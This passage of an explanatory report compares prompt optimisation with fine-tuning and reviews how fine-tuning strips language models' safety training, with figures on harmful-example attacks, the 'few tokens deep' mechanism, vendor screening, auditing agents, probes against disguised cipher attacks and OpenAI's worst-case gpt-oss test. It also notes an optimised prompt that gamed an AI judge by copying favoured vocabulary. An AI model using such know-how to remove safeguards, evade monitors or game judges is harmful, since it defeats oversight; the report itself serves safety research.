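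GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, by 12.2 points. Agrawal and colleagues compared it only with other ways of improving prompts on this model, so a customer can't tell from this result whether fine-tuning would have done better. Prompts do have the practical advantage that they can move between models. An adapter trained for Qwen3 8B would be useless on GPT-4.1 Mini, but the prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points.

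### Later tests of GEPA

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tested GEPA on a DeepSeek reasoning model that the researchers ran themselves. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. A hand-improved prompt raised accuracy by only 2.0 points, which could have been chance. Much of GEPA's improvement came from the format of the answers. The new prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers as letters, so the scoring program accepted answers it had previously rejected for their format. An instruction to stop after the final answer helped cut the average response time by 30%. The result comes from one run of GEPA, and another run might find a worse prompt.

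GEPA can also make a bad prompt worse. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports that when GEPA started from a defective prompt for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. The paper's own method, which separates guessing the cause of a failure from rewriting the prompt and sometimes restarts from scratch, reached 87.6% from the same prompt. The model could evidently already solve most of the problems, and GEPA had failed to find the fault in the prompt.

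An optional step in GEPA merges two successful prompts. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) notes that, in the original results, merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 1.14 points and lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.45. On IFBench, merging left Qwen about nine points below its starting score.

The elaborate search may not be necessary. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) keep a single prompt and have a strong model revise it repeatedly after reading the results. This matched or beat GEPA with fewer trial runs, and its advantage grew as the revising model got stronger. According to Wahi, Chang and Chen also found that GRPO did better on some tasks.

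Any automatic method, whether it changes prompts or weights, can raise a model's score by exploiting the scoring program, without making the model better at the task. Wahi describes a production system in which one model judged another's explanations of software defects. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge rated highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

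A developer who reads the prompt may notice such a trick, but the effect of a prompt isn't always obvious from its text. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for harmless-looking additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME. Remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut the score from 76% to 10%. In most of its responses, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer.

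### Using both

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) combined GEPA with reinforcement fine-tuning. Although two of them had worked on GEPA, they write that better prompts alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. This is a more modest claim for prompting than the GEPA paper's subtitle, *Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning*. Both claims can be true if the gains from better prompts come quickly and then level off, while training takes longer but improves performance more.

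Their method alternates between optimising prompts and training the model. GEPA first finds four or eight good prompts for the model in its current state. The model then gets six rounds of training. It attempts each problem several times under different prompts, and training favours the attempts that score above the average for that problem. GEPA then updates the prompts for the changed model, and the cycle repeats. The researchers compared this method with reinforcement fine-tuning alone, using 8-billion-parameter Qwen models.

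| Task | Reduction in training steps to reach the best score of training alone | Estimated ceiling, training alone | Estimated ceiling, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output of code | 3.0 times fewer | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 1.4 times fewer | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims (a harder version of HoVer) | 3.0 times fewer | 17.3% | 25.0% |

The researchers estimated the ceilings by fitting curves to the scores and extending them beyond the last training step, so the ceilings are less certain than the savings in steps.

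At the same score, the combined method also caused the model's answers to drift up to 70% less from the original model's, as measured by the KL term in the first section. This is probably because the prompt holds the task-specific advice, so the weights don't need to. The smaller change made a large difference when the model was later trained on another task. After learning mathematics by reinforcement learning alone, a model scored close to zero on checking claims, even after 400 steps of training on that task. A model that had learned mathematics with both methods did almost as well on the new task as one never trained on mathematics.

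*RLPE* (2026) combines the methods differently, using reinforcement learning to train a small open-weight model to write prompts for another model. Since the other model's weights stay the same, this approach could also work for customers of a closed model.

### When training pays for itself

If a tuned model and a long prompt work equally well, the choice comes down to cost. Suppose training costs $F$ once and saves $L$ prompt tokens on every call, each costing $p$. If the vendor charges an extra $d$ per call for running the tuned model, training pays for itself after

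$$N = \frac{F}{L\,p - d}$$

calls. Take $F$ = \$500, $L$ = 5,000 tokens, $p$ = \$0.50 per million tokens and $d$ = 0. Each call then saves a quarter of a cent, and training pays for itself after 200,000 calls. At 1,000 calls a day, that takes about 200 days. If the vendor replaces the model before then, the customer has to pay for training again.

When many calls share the same prompt, $p$ should be the cached price. Fifty cents is realistic, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists it as the cached price for the fast mode of Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor. At the standard mode's price of \$0.20, the break-even point would rise to 500,000 calls. Composer serves only as an example of a price here, because Cursor doesn't offer customers a way to fine-tune it, and the calculation is hypothetical for any model that customers can't tune.

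Cheaper caching makes training harder to justify. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that the average cost per task on one of its benchmarks fell from \$5.84 with Anthropic's Fable 5 to \$2.68 with Fable 5.1, and attributes the savings to new cache pricing.

The other terms can change the answer just as much:

- **Prompt length.** Many prompts are much shorter than 5,000 tokens. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA expanded a prompt for checking an agent's tool calls from 358 to 1,599 tokens, which improved two accuracy scores by 1.5 and 2.8 points. If training could replace the 1,241 added tokens, it would take about 806,000 calls to recover \$500.
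- **Extra charges.** If each call also processes 1,000 other tokens, and the tuned model costs \$2.50 more per million of them, $d$ is a quarter of a cent. That cancels the whole saving, and training never pays.
- **Staff time.** Somebody has to prepare the data and test the result. If that brings $F$ to \$20,000, the break-even point is eight million calls. Writing a good prompt also takes work, so $F$ should include only the additional cost of training.

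A difference in quality can outweigh all of these. If the tuned model is worth $v$ more per call, the formula becomes $N = F/(Lp - d + v)$. For example, if the tuned model resolves one more request in every hundred and a resolved request is worth a dollar, $v$ is one cent and the break-even point falls from 200,000 calls to 40,000.

A company can save far more by training a small model to replace a large one. Intercom, which sells customer service software, was spending \$250,000 a month on GPT for a single summarisation task, according to the podcast Chain of Thought. It switched to a fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and saved almost all of that money. At that rate, even a million-dollar training project would pay for itself in just over four months.

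### Companies that train their own models

Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, whom Sawers quotes, thinks the industry has split between a few companies, such as Cursor and Cognition, that train models more than ever and everyone else, who work on the harness (the prompts, tools and tests around a model). Forrester, a consultancy that sells advice on such projects, lists further examples of companies training models in law (Thomson Reuters and Harvey) and insurance (Travelers), but calls the number of companies releasing these models a "relative trickle".

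The most detailed account is Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Composer 2 started as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor trained it further on a large amount of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in the same harness that customers use. The score depended mainly on code quality, but also on how the model worked. For instance, the model lost points for writing a to-do list and not finishing it. A penalty for length rose steeply at first and then more gently, which encouraged quick answers to easy requests and left room for long work on hard ones.

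Cursor publishes scores and costs on CursorBench, a set of tasks from real coding sessions. These are some of the results from version 3.1, which predates Fable 5.1.

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, maximum effort | 72.9% | \$18.02 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 64.8% | \$11.02 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | 64.3% | \$4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | \$0.55 |

On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2.5 came within about a point of GPT-5.5 at an eighth of the cost, but it was almost ten points behind Fable 5. Cursor had an interest in the result, since it also trained the model in its own harness and set the model's price. However, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the independent firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task.

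Apart from price, one reason to own a model is that a company can lose access to somebody else's. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed its product Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). OpenAI had planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on November 12, then granted a temporary extension with no announced end date.

Intercom made a similar change to Fin, its customer service agent. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* says that the company's own model, Apex 1.0, now answers nearly all of Fin's English-language chats and emails in place of Claude Sonnet 4.0. Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 and 69.6% for Sonnet 4.6, according to company figures in Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training*. Fin resolves almost two million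 issues a week, so two percentage points amount to tens of thousands of conversations a week.

Intercom emphasises a larger improvement in its announcement, from 68% to 75%, but that is one customer's result and the comparison is with the older model. The announcement is also a sales pitch, in which Intercom argues that competitors are at least a year behind. Intercom built Apex on an open-weight model but wouldn't say which one, so outsiders can't check how much the training added. VentureBeat criticised the company for claiming to be transparent about the base model.

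Fin's history also partly supports the view that the harness matters most. On *Chain of Thought*, Intercom's chief AI officer said that the share of issues Fin resolved had risen from 30% to nearly 70%, mostly because of the systems around the main model. But several of those systems, such as the one that ranks retrieved documents by relevance, are custom models. Intercom was training models for small parts of its product well before it replaced the main model.

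The results above show that a specialised model can compete with a more expensive general one, which is what a buyer wants to know. They don't isolate the effect of training, because none of them compares a company's trained model with the open-weight model it started from under the best possible prompt. They also provide little evidence about the value of a self-serve fine-tuning service, where a customer typically uploads some examples, whereas Cursor changed all of its model's weights in two large rounds of training.

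### Which method suits which task

Prompting is usually enough to get the required output format when somebody can state the rule, as in the MATH-500 experiment. The instruction is also easy to update when the format changes.

A prompt is the right place for a tone that a developer can describe, but it may not change a broader tendency. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tests ways to make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions only when a human adviser would. GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer, used about 8,000 scored answers and found no instruction better than the original. The paper's own method trains the weights. Automatic prompting can also make a model repetitive. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that GEPA made the same model somewhat better at a game, but the number of different ways it played in 200 attempts fell from 96 to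 6.

A prompt can save time by asking for a shorter answer. Larger speedups usually require a smaller model, which may need training to do the job well. In *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026), Cognition and the training company Applied Compute describe such a model, which they advertise as finding bugs ten times faster.

Sorting millions of similar messages into the same few categories is a good case for a small tuned model, because the task stays the same and the volume justifies the cost of training. Such a model may do badly on unfamiliar material. SWE-Check, a model tuned to find bugs, matched Opus 4.6 on bugs like those in its training, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed bugs and false alarms. On other bugs it still trailed Opus 4.6 by 0.29, down from 0.49 before training.

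Training has an advantage in long agent work because many of the necessary skills are hard to put into instructions, such as knowing what to remember after hours of work. Composer 2 summarizes its own progress when it runs out of context, and training rewards the summaries that lead to a correct result. Cursor found that these summaries consistently caused fewer errors than having a separate prompt compress the history, and used far fewer tokens. But Fable 5 was still the better choice on Cursor's own benchmark for customers who care more about accuracy than price.

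AI companies now also train their models to work in the companies' own harnesses, which could make prompting less effective for people who use other harnesses. Breunig's *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* describes a developer who struggled to get a GPT model to behave as he wanted in an independent harness. Fine-tuning could once have removed the habits a model learns from this training. Breunig expects that without fine-tuning, frontier models will become more like appliances, reliable for their intended use but difficult to adapt to anything else.

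## How fine-tuning weakens safety training

The main safety reason for restricting fine-tuning is that it can remove a model's refusals. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests such as those for malware or help with fraud. In 2023, researchers undid most of that training in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the training. Vendors have several defences, but none is reliable by itself. How much a restriction protects the public also depends on what attackers can do with models they download.

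A model that has lost its refusals does harm only when someone asks it to, unlike a model with emergent misalignment, which suggests harmful ideas without being asked.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, which let them change only the number of passes through the data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, themselves. Their test had 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the rates below are the share of answers that scored 5.

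| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. The researchers used each dataset's prompt both before and after training, so it can't explain the change.

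Each harmful example paired a request with an answer that complied, and none of the test requests appeared in the training data. Ten examples can't teach a model eleven kinds of wrongdoing, so the training must have elicited answers the model could already write. The same researchers draw this conclusion in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

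Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass through either raised its harmfulness rate more than fivefold. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety was weaker. On Llama, larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened safety further. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high school students and assumes that the original safeguards still work.

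These rates measure how often answers break a usage policy, not how much they would help a criminal. Answers from a model of GPT-3.5's ability may often have helped very little.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety training. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. The other is a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, so that training a model to be more helpful makes it less harmless.

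A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed a more specific mechanism in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text what usually follows an apology, so safety training can produce good test results just by making the apology likely.

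To check whether real safety training works this way, they compared the two versions of the model at each position $k$ of a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$:

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

In both the Llama and Gemma models, $D_k$ was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. If safety training affected the whole answer, $D_k$ would have stayed high throughout.

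The usual training methods do little to teach a model more than this. People who write example refusals don't write answers that start helping with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once rarely goes on to produce text that the grader would penalise.

Fine-tuning makes the largest updates on the tokens that a model gives the lowest probability, as the loss function in the first section shows. For a model with safety training, those are the first tokens of an answer that complies with a harmful request. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the updates were both largest on those tokens. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

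The same mechanism probably explains some of the damage that harmless data does to safety training, because nearly every answer in a dataset like Alpaca begins by complying. It doesn't explain why safety weakened more for some categories of request than for others.

The 2024 experiments tested two remedies. One was to add safety training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, which often made models harder to jailbreak. The other was to limit how far fine-tuning can move the probabilities of the first few tokens, which made safety training hold up better under harmful fine-tuning. A vendor could build this limit into its fine-tuning service because it runs the training.

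### Results on newer models

Larger and newer models have the same weakness. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites researchers who removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 harmful examples. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 specially designed examples through commercial services raised Claude 3 Haiku's harmful-answer rate from 1% to 72% and brought GPT-4o's to 57%. Ordinary fine-tuning left GPT-4o's rate at 4%, possibly because OpenAI had by then tightened its moderation of tuned models.

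OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, released in 2025, also lost much of its safety training when fine-tuned on harmless data. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026), plain fine-tuning cut its safety score from 99.6% to 66.9% on one set of harmful requests, AdvBench, and from 85.5% to 22.1% on another, Sorry-Bench. Microsoft (2026) trained the same model on a single, fairly mild prompt about fake news, and it became more permissive in every category of Sorry-Bench. According to TechInformed, Microsoft tested this approach on fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

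Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always leave a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) object that earlier researchers chose their training settings more or less arbitrarily, while a real customer trains until the model does its job well. They tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless datasets, mostly with checkable answers, and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered. By the last pass, when accuracy on the task was usually highest, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had become safer, and only the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, was less safe on average.

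The 2023 figures for Alpaca and Dolly come from a single pass over the training data, so they may overstate the harm to a customer who trains for longer. Qi and colleagues noticed that extra passes didn't necessarily raise the rate of harmful answers. They suggested, less reassuringly, that an overtrained model may simply be worse at answering any request, including harmful ones.

Automated judges also make the results harder to interpret. After training on multiple-choice questions, a Qwen model often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, the main judge used by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, marked many of these answers as unsafe, even though they contained no harmful information.

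There is strong evidence that deliberate attacks can weaken safety training, but the accidental damage varies a lot with the model and the training settings. The closed models tested are fairly old, and the newest is GPT-4.1, from 2025.

### Defences at each stage

A vendor that runs a fine-tuning service can step in before, during and after the training.

A vendor can first screen the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues ran existing filters on their 100 openly harmful examples. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Perspective flagged 4% of the requests and 17% of the answers, and Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. The screening that OpenAI applied to fine-tuning jobs at the time stopped none of the examples. But when GPT-4 was asked to judge them, it gave all 100 the worst score. A capable model can evidently catch an attack this crude, if the vendor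 will pay to run it and customers accept automated review of their data.

Data with nothing harmful in it is a much bigger problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety, and that toxicity filters have nothing to detect in them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misaligned.

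The vendor can mix safety examples, which are harmful requests followed by refusals, into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 100 harmful examples in the data, 10 safety examples lowered the harmful-answer rate from 91.8% to 72.1%, 50 lowered it to 26.4%, and 100 lowered it to 23.0%. That last rate is still about thirteen times the original 1.8%. When the fine-tuning data was Alpaca, 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better (22.1%).

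Developers can also try to harden a model before anyone fine-tunes it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tested several such methods and found that harmful fine-tuning substantially reduced refusals under all of them. But fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful content, since a model may respond to a harmful request with something harmless.

The vendor can then test the tuned model before releasing it to the customer. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, that automates this. The agent could read the training data, question the model from before and after tuning, and run safety tests. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and a score above a chosen threshold raised an alarm. The researchers tuned GPT models on eight malicious datasets that all got past ordinary content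 moderation, and on five harmless ones. They ran 20 audits of each.

| What the agent could use | Malicious jobs caught, 1% false alarms | Malicious jobs caught, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All three | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The full set of tools, including tests adapted to the data | 56.2% | 60.1% |

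Questioning the models was nearly useless unless the agent had also read the data and knew what to ask. This fits the earlier experiments on misalignment that appears only when triggered.

More tools didn't always improve detection. When the threshold allowed no false alarms, the full set of tools caught 6.2% of malicious fine-tuning jobs, while a smaller set caught 45.3%. Some of the false alarms were partly right, because harmless data had weakened the model's safety training.

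What a 1% false-alarm rate means in practice depends on how rare attacks are. If a share $m$ of all jobs is malicious, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.562\,m}{0.562\,m + 0.01\,(1-m)}$$

If one fine-tuning job in a thousand is malicious, only about 5% of alarms are real. Out of 100,000 jobs, the vendor would investigate about 1,055 and find 56 attacks. The investigations would annoy many customers, but a large company could probably afford them. A safety team would worry more about the 44 attacks that get through. The false-alarm rate is also very rough because it rests on 100 audits of five harmless models, so a single audit changes it by a full percentage point.

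On the other hand, the 56.2% applies to attacks chosen because they pass content screening. It comes on top of whatever screening catches.

Finally, the vendor can monitor the tuned model while the customer uses it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) compares three kinds of monitor on one class of attack, in which the harmful text is disguised. The first is a separate, trusted model that reads the requests. The second is the tuned model, which judges the requests it receives, though an attacker who chose its training data may have corrupted its judgement. The third is a probe that reads the tuned model's internal activity. The probes did best, with detection accuracy above 99% and low to moderate false-alarm rates, and they worked on variants of the attack that they hadn't been trained on. They need little compute, but the researchers didn't test them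 on other classes of attack.

Stanford HAI concluded in 2024 that no defence could be guaranteed to prevent attacks, and nothing published since contradicts this. Later work does suggest that a vendor who uses all of these methods can make attacks much harder than they were in 2023.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can try to harden a model before publishing its weights, but afterwards it can't screen the data other people use to fine-tune the model, mix in safety examples, or test and monitor the versions they make. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore assumed that attackers would fine-tune it and tried to find out how dangerous the result could be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful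 requests, which reveals little about a version that somebody has trained further.

The researchers worked with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and imagined an attacker with expert staff, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement fine-tuning with OpenAI's own best methods, which reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming the model's general ability. They then trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking, with a computer terminal.

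The researchers compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from it with jailbreaks.

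In biology, the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, but on most tests some existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training.

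The extra training made hardly any difference in hacking. The scores stayed below o3's, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too early, which training on hacking exercises didn't fix.

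OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this training didn't bring the model to the High level. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open-weight models the same malicious training, so their comparison probably overstates how much more dangerous gpt-oss is. Other limitations could have led them to underestimate the danger. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. But o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained with less filtering, did about equally well on biology, which is some evidence that this last gain would be small.

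METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth asked for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds in advance, but it didn't disclose them or the reasoning behind them. This is a serious gap, because the study's central claim is that the model stays below the High threshold, which outsiders can't see. They can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they have to trust OpenAI's judgment that o3 was safe enough.

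The review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version. METR says the removal didn't change its conclusions.

### How much a restriction prevents

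An attacker who can't fine-tune a closed model has two alternatives: prompting that model, or downloading another one and fine-tuning it. Let $A$ be the harmful ability the attacker would get by fine-tuning the closed model, $P$ what prompting it gives, and $O$ what the best fine-tuned open-weight model gives. Withholding fine-tuning then denies the attacker

$$\Delta = \max\big(0,\; A - \max(P, O)\big)$$

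Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula implies that the safety argument is strong when $\Delta$ is large. This happens when a closed model is well ahead of every open-weight one and also resists jailbreaks. Fine-tuning would then be the only way to reach the model's most dangerous abilities, and the published defences miss too many attacks for a vendor to rely on them when one successful attack could be catastrophic.

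For o3 in August 2025, $\Delta$ was probably small. On SecureBio's biology tests, the maliciously trained gpt-oss matched o3, so an attacker with enough money and skill could get similar help by downloading gpt-oss and training it the same way. On the hacking tests, o3 did better than gpt-oss but refused only 0.7% of the time, so removing its refusals would have gained an attacker almost nothing. Further training might have made o3 better at hacking, though it did little for gpt-oss. These results don't carry over to later models, closed or open.

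If attackers can download a comparable model, withholding fine-tuning mostly sends them elsewhere. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) finds that refusals haven't become uniformly harder to remove from the newest open-weight models. A malicious user may well prefer a downloaded model anyway, since no vendor can inspect the training data, monitor the answers or close the account. Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones. The risks are still not equal, because a vendor that offers fine-tuning keeps all those controls.

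The case for a restriction can therefore weaken over time. A vendor might reasonably withhold fine-tuning when a model is new and far ahead of open-weight models, then allow it once those models catch up. But Wallace and colleagues warn against looking only at the added risk of each release. If every developer argues that its model is barely more dangerous than what is already available, a series of small increases in risk can lead to very dangerous models. The warning applies equally to a vendor deciding whether to offer fine-tuning.

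Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, and the existence of open-weight models does not reduce that risk. A school that tunes a tutoring model needs that model to stay safe. For accidental damage, the evidence supports testing and safety examples more than a ban, since an honest customer has no reason to evade either measure. If the vendor stops offering fine-tuning and the school switches to an open-weight model, the same fine-tuning can still weaken the safeguards, and the school has to discover this itself.

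## OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 2023 to 2027

OpenAI opened its fine-tuning service in August 2023, promising customers models that followed instructions more closely and needed shorter prompts. It later added GPT-4o and a reasoning model to the service, but never opened the GPT-5 family to the public for tuning. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was closing the service, it told customers that newer models follow instructions better and that prompting now costs less. It didn't cite safety. Better instruction-following and cheaper prompting were nearly the same needs that had led it to open the service. OpenAI will accept its last training jobs on January 6, 2027, and the remaining models that customers can tune are due to shut down eight days later.

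### From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o

OpenAI's fine-tuning service already covered its older GPT-3 models when the company added GPT-3.5 Turbo. The service was self-serve, so a developer could upload a file of examples and start training without dealing with OpenAI's staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, customers wanted a model that always answered in German when told to, produced data in a format their software could read, or kept to the tone of their brand. On some narrow tasks, a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could also match or beat GPT-4.

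OpenAI said it would screen all training data with its moderation tool and a second system based on GPT-4, to preserve the model's safety features. Later that year, harmful examples submitted by Qi and colleagues passed this screening.

Early testers had shortened their prompts by up to 90% by training the instructions into the model. That saved less money than it suggests, because OpenAI charged more per token for a tuned model. Suppose the tuned price is $r$ times the ordinary price, and tuning lets a customer cut a fraction $s$ of the prompt. The input then costs $r(1-s)$ times what it did before, so it gets cheaper only if

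$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

At launch, $r$ was 8, so a customer who cut 90% of the prompt saved a fifth of the input cost but paid eight times as much for the output. Tuning made more financial sense for someone who would otherwise have used GPT-4, whose input price was 2.5 times the tuned model's.

The extra charge later fell considerably. The table gives prices per million input tokens. The ordinary GPT-4o price comes from VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

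| Date | Model | Ordinary price | Tuned price | Cut in the prompt needed to break even on input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | \$1.50 | \$12.00 | 87.5% |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | \$1.00 | \$3.00 | 66.7% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | \$2.50 | \$3.75 | 33.3% |

OpenAI had promised GPT-4 tuning for the autumn of 2023. That November, its *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) introduced an experimental programme with restricted access. Early results indicated that it took more work to improve meaningfully on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, where tuning had brought substantial gains. Developers already tuning GPT-3.5 would be able to apply as the "quality and safety" of GPT-4 tuning improved. So OpenAI did make safety a condition of wider access at this point, though it didn't describe the safety problem. The remark about small gains anticipates OpenAI's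 argument in 2026, since a model that starts out better leaves less for tuning to fix.

On the same day, OpenAI launched a Custom Models programme for selected organisations. Its researchers would train a version of GPT-4 for each customer. The programme was meant for customers with billions of tokens of their own data, and OpenAI warned that it would be expensive.

By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). The job site Indeed had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its recommendations to job seekers. This shortened its prompts by 80% and let it send about 20 million messages a month, up from under a million. For Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, OpenAI's staff had trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens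 of case law. Lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time, although Harvey's real alternative would have been GPT-4 with the relevant cases in its prompt. OpenAI predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models.

Fine-tuning for GPT-4o followed in August 2024, this time for every paying developer. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) called it one of the features developers had requested most, and claimed that a few dozen examples could give strong results. Its main success story was Genie, a coding assistant from Cosine that ran on a tuned GPT-4o. Genie scored 43.8%, the best result at the time, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. OpenAI also described safety measures beyond screening the data, including automated tests of the tuned models and monitoring of their use. It promised to keep investing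 in customisation, but the same page now opens with a notice that the platform is closing.

OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses in 2025. Sawers recounts that a guide for companies that year compared an ordinary GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned model to a tailored one.

### The limits on reinforcement fine-tuning

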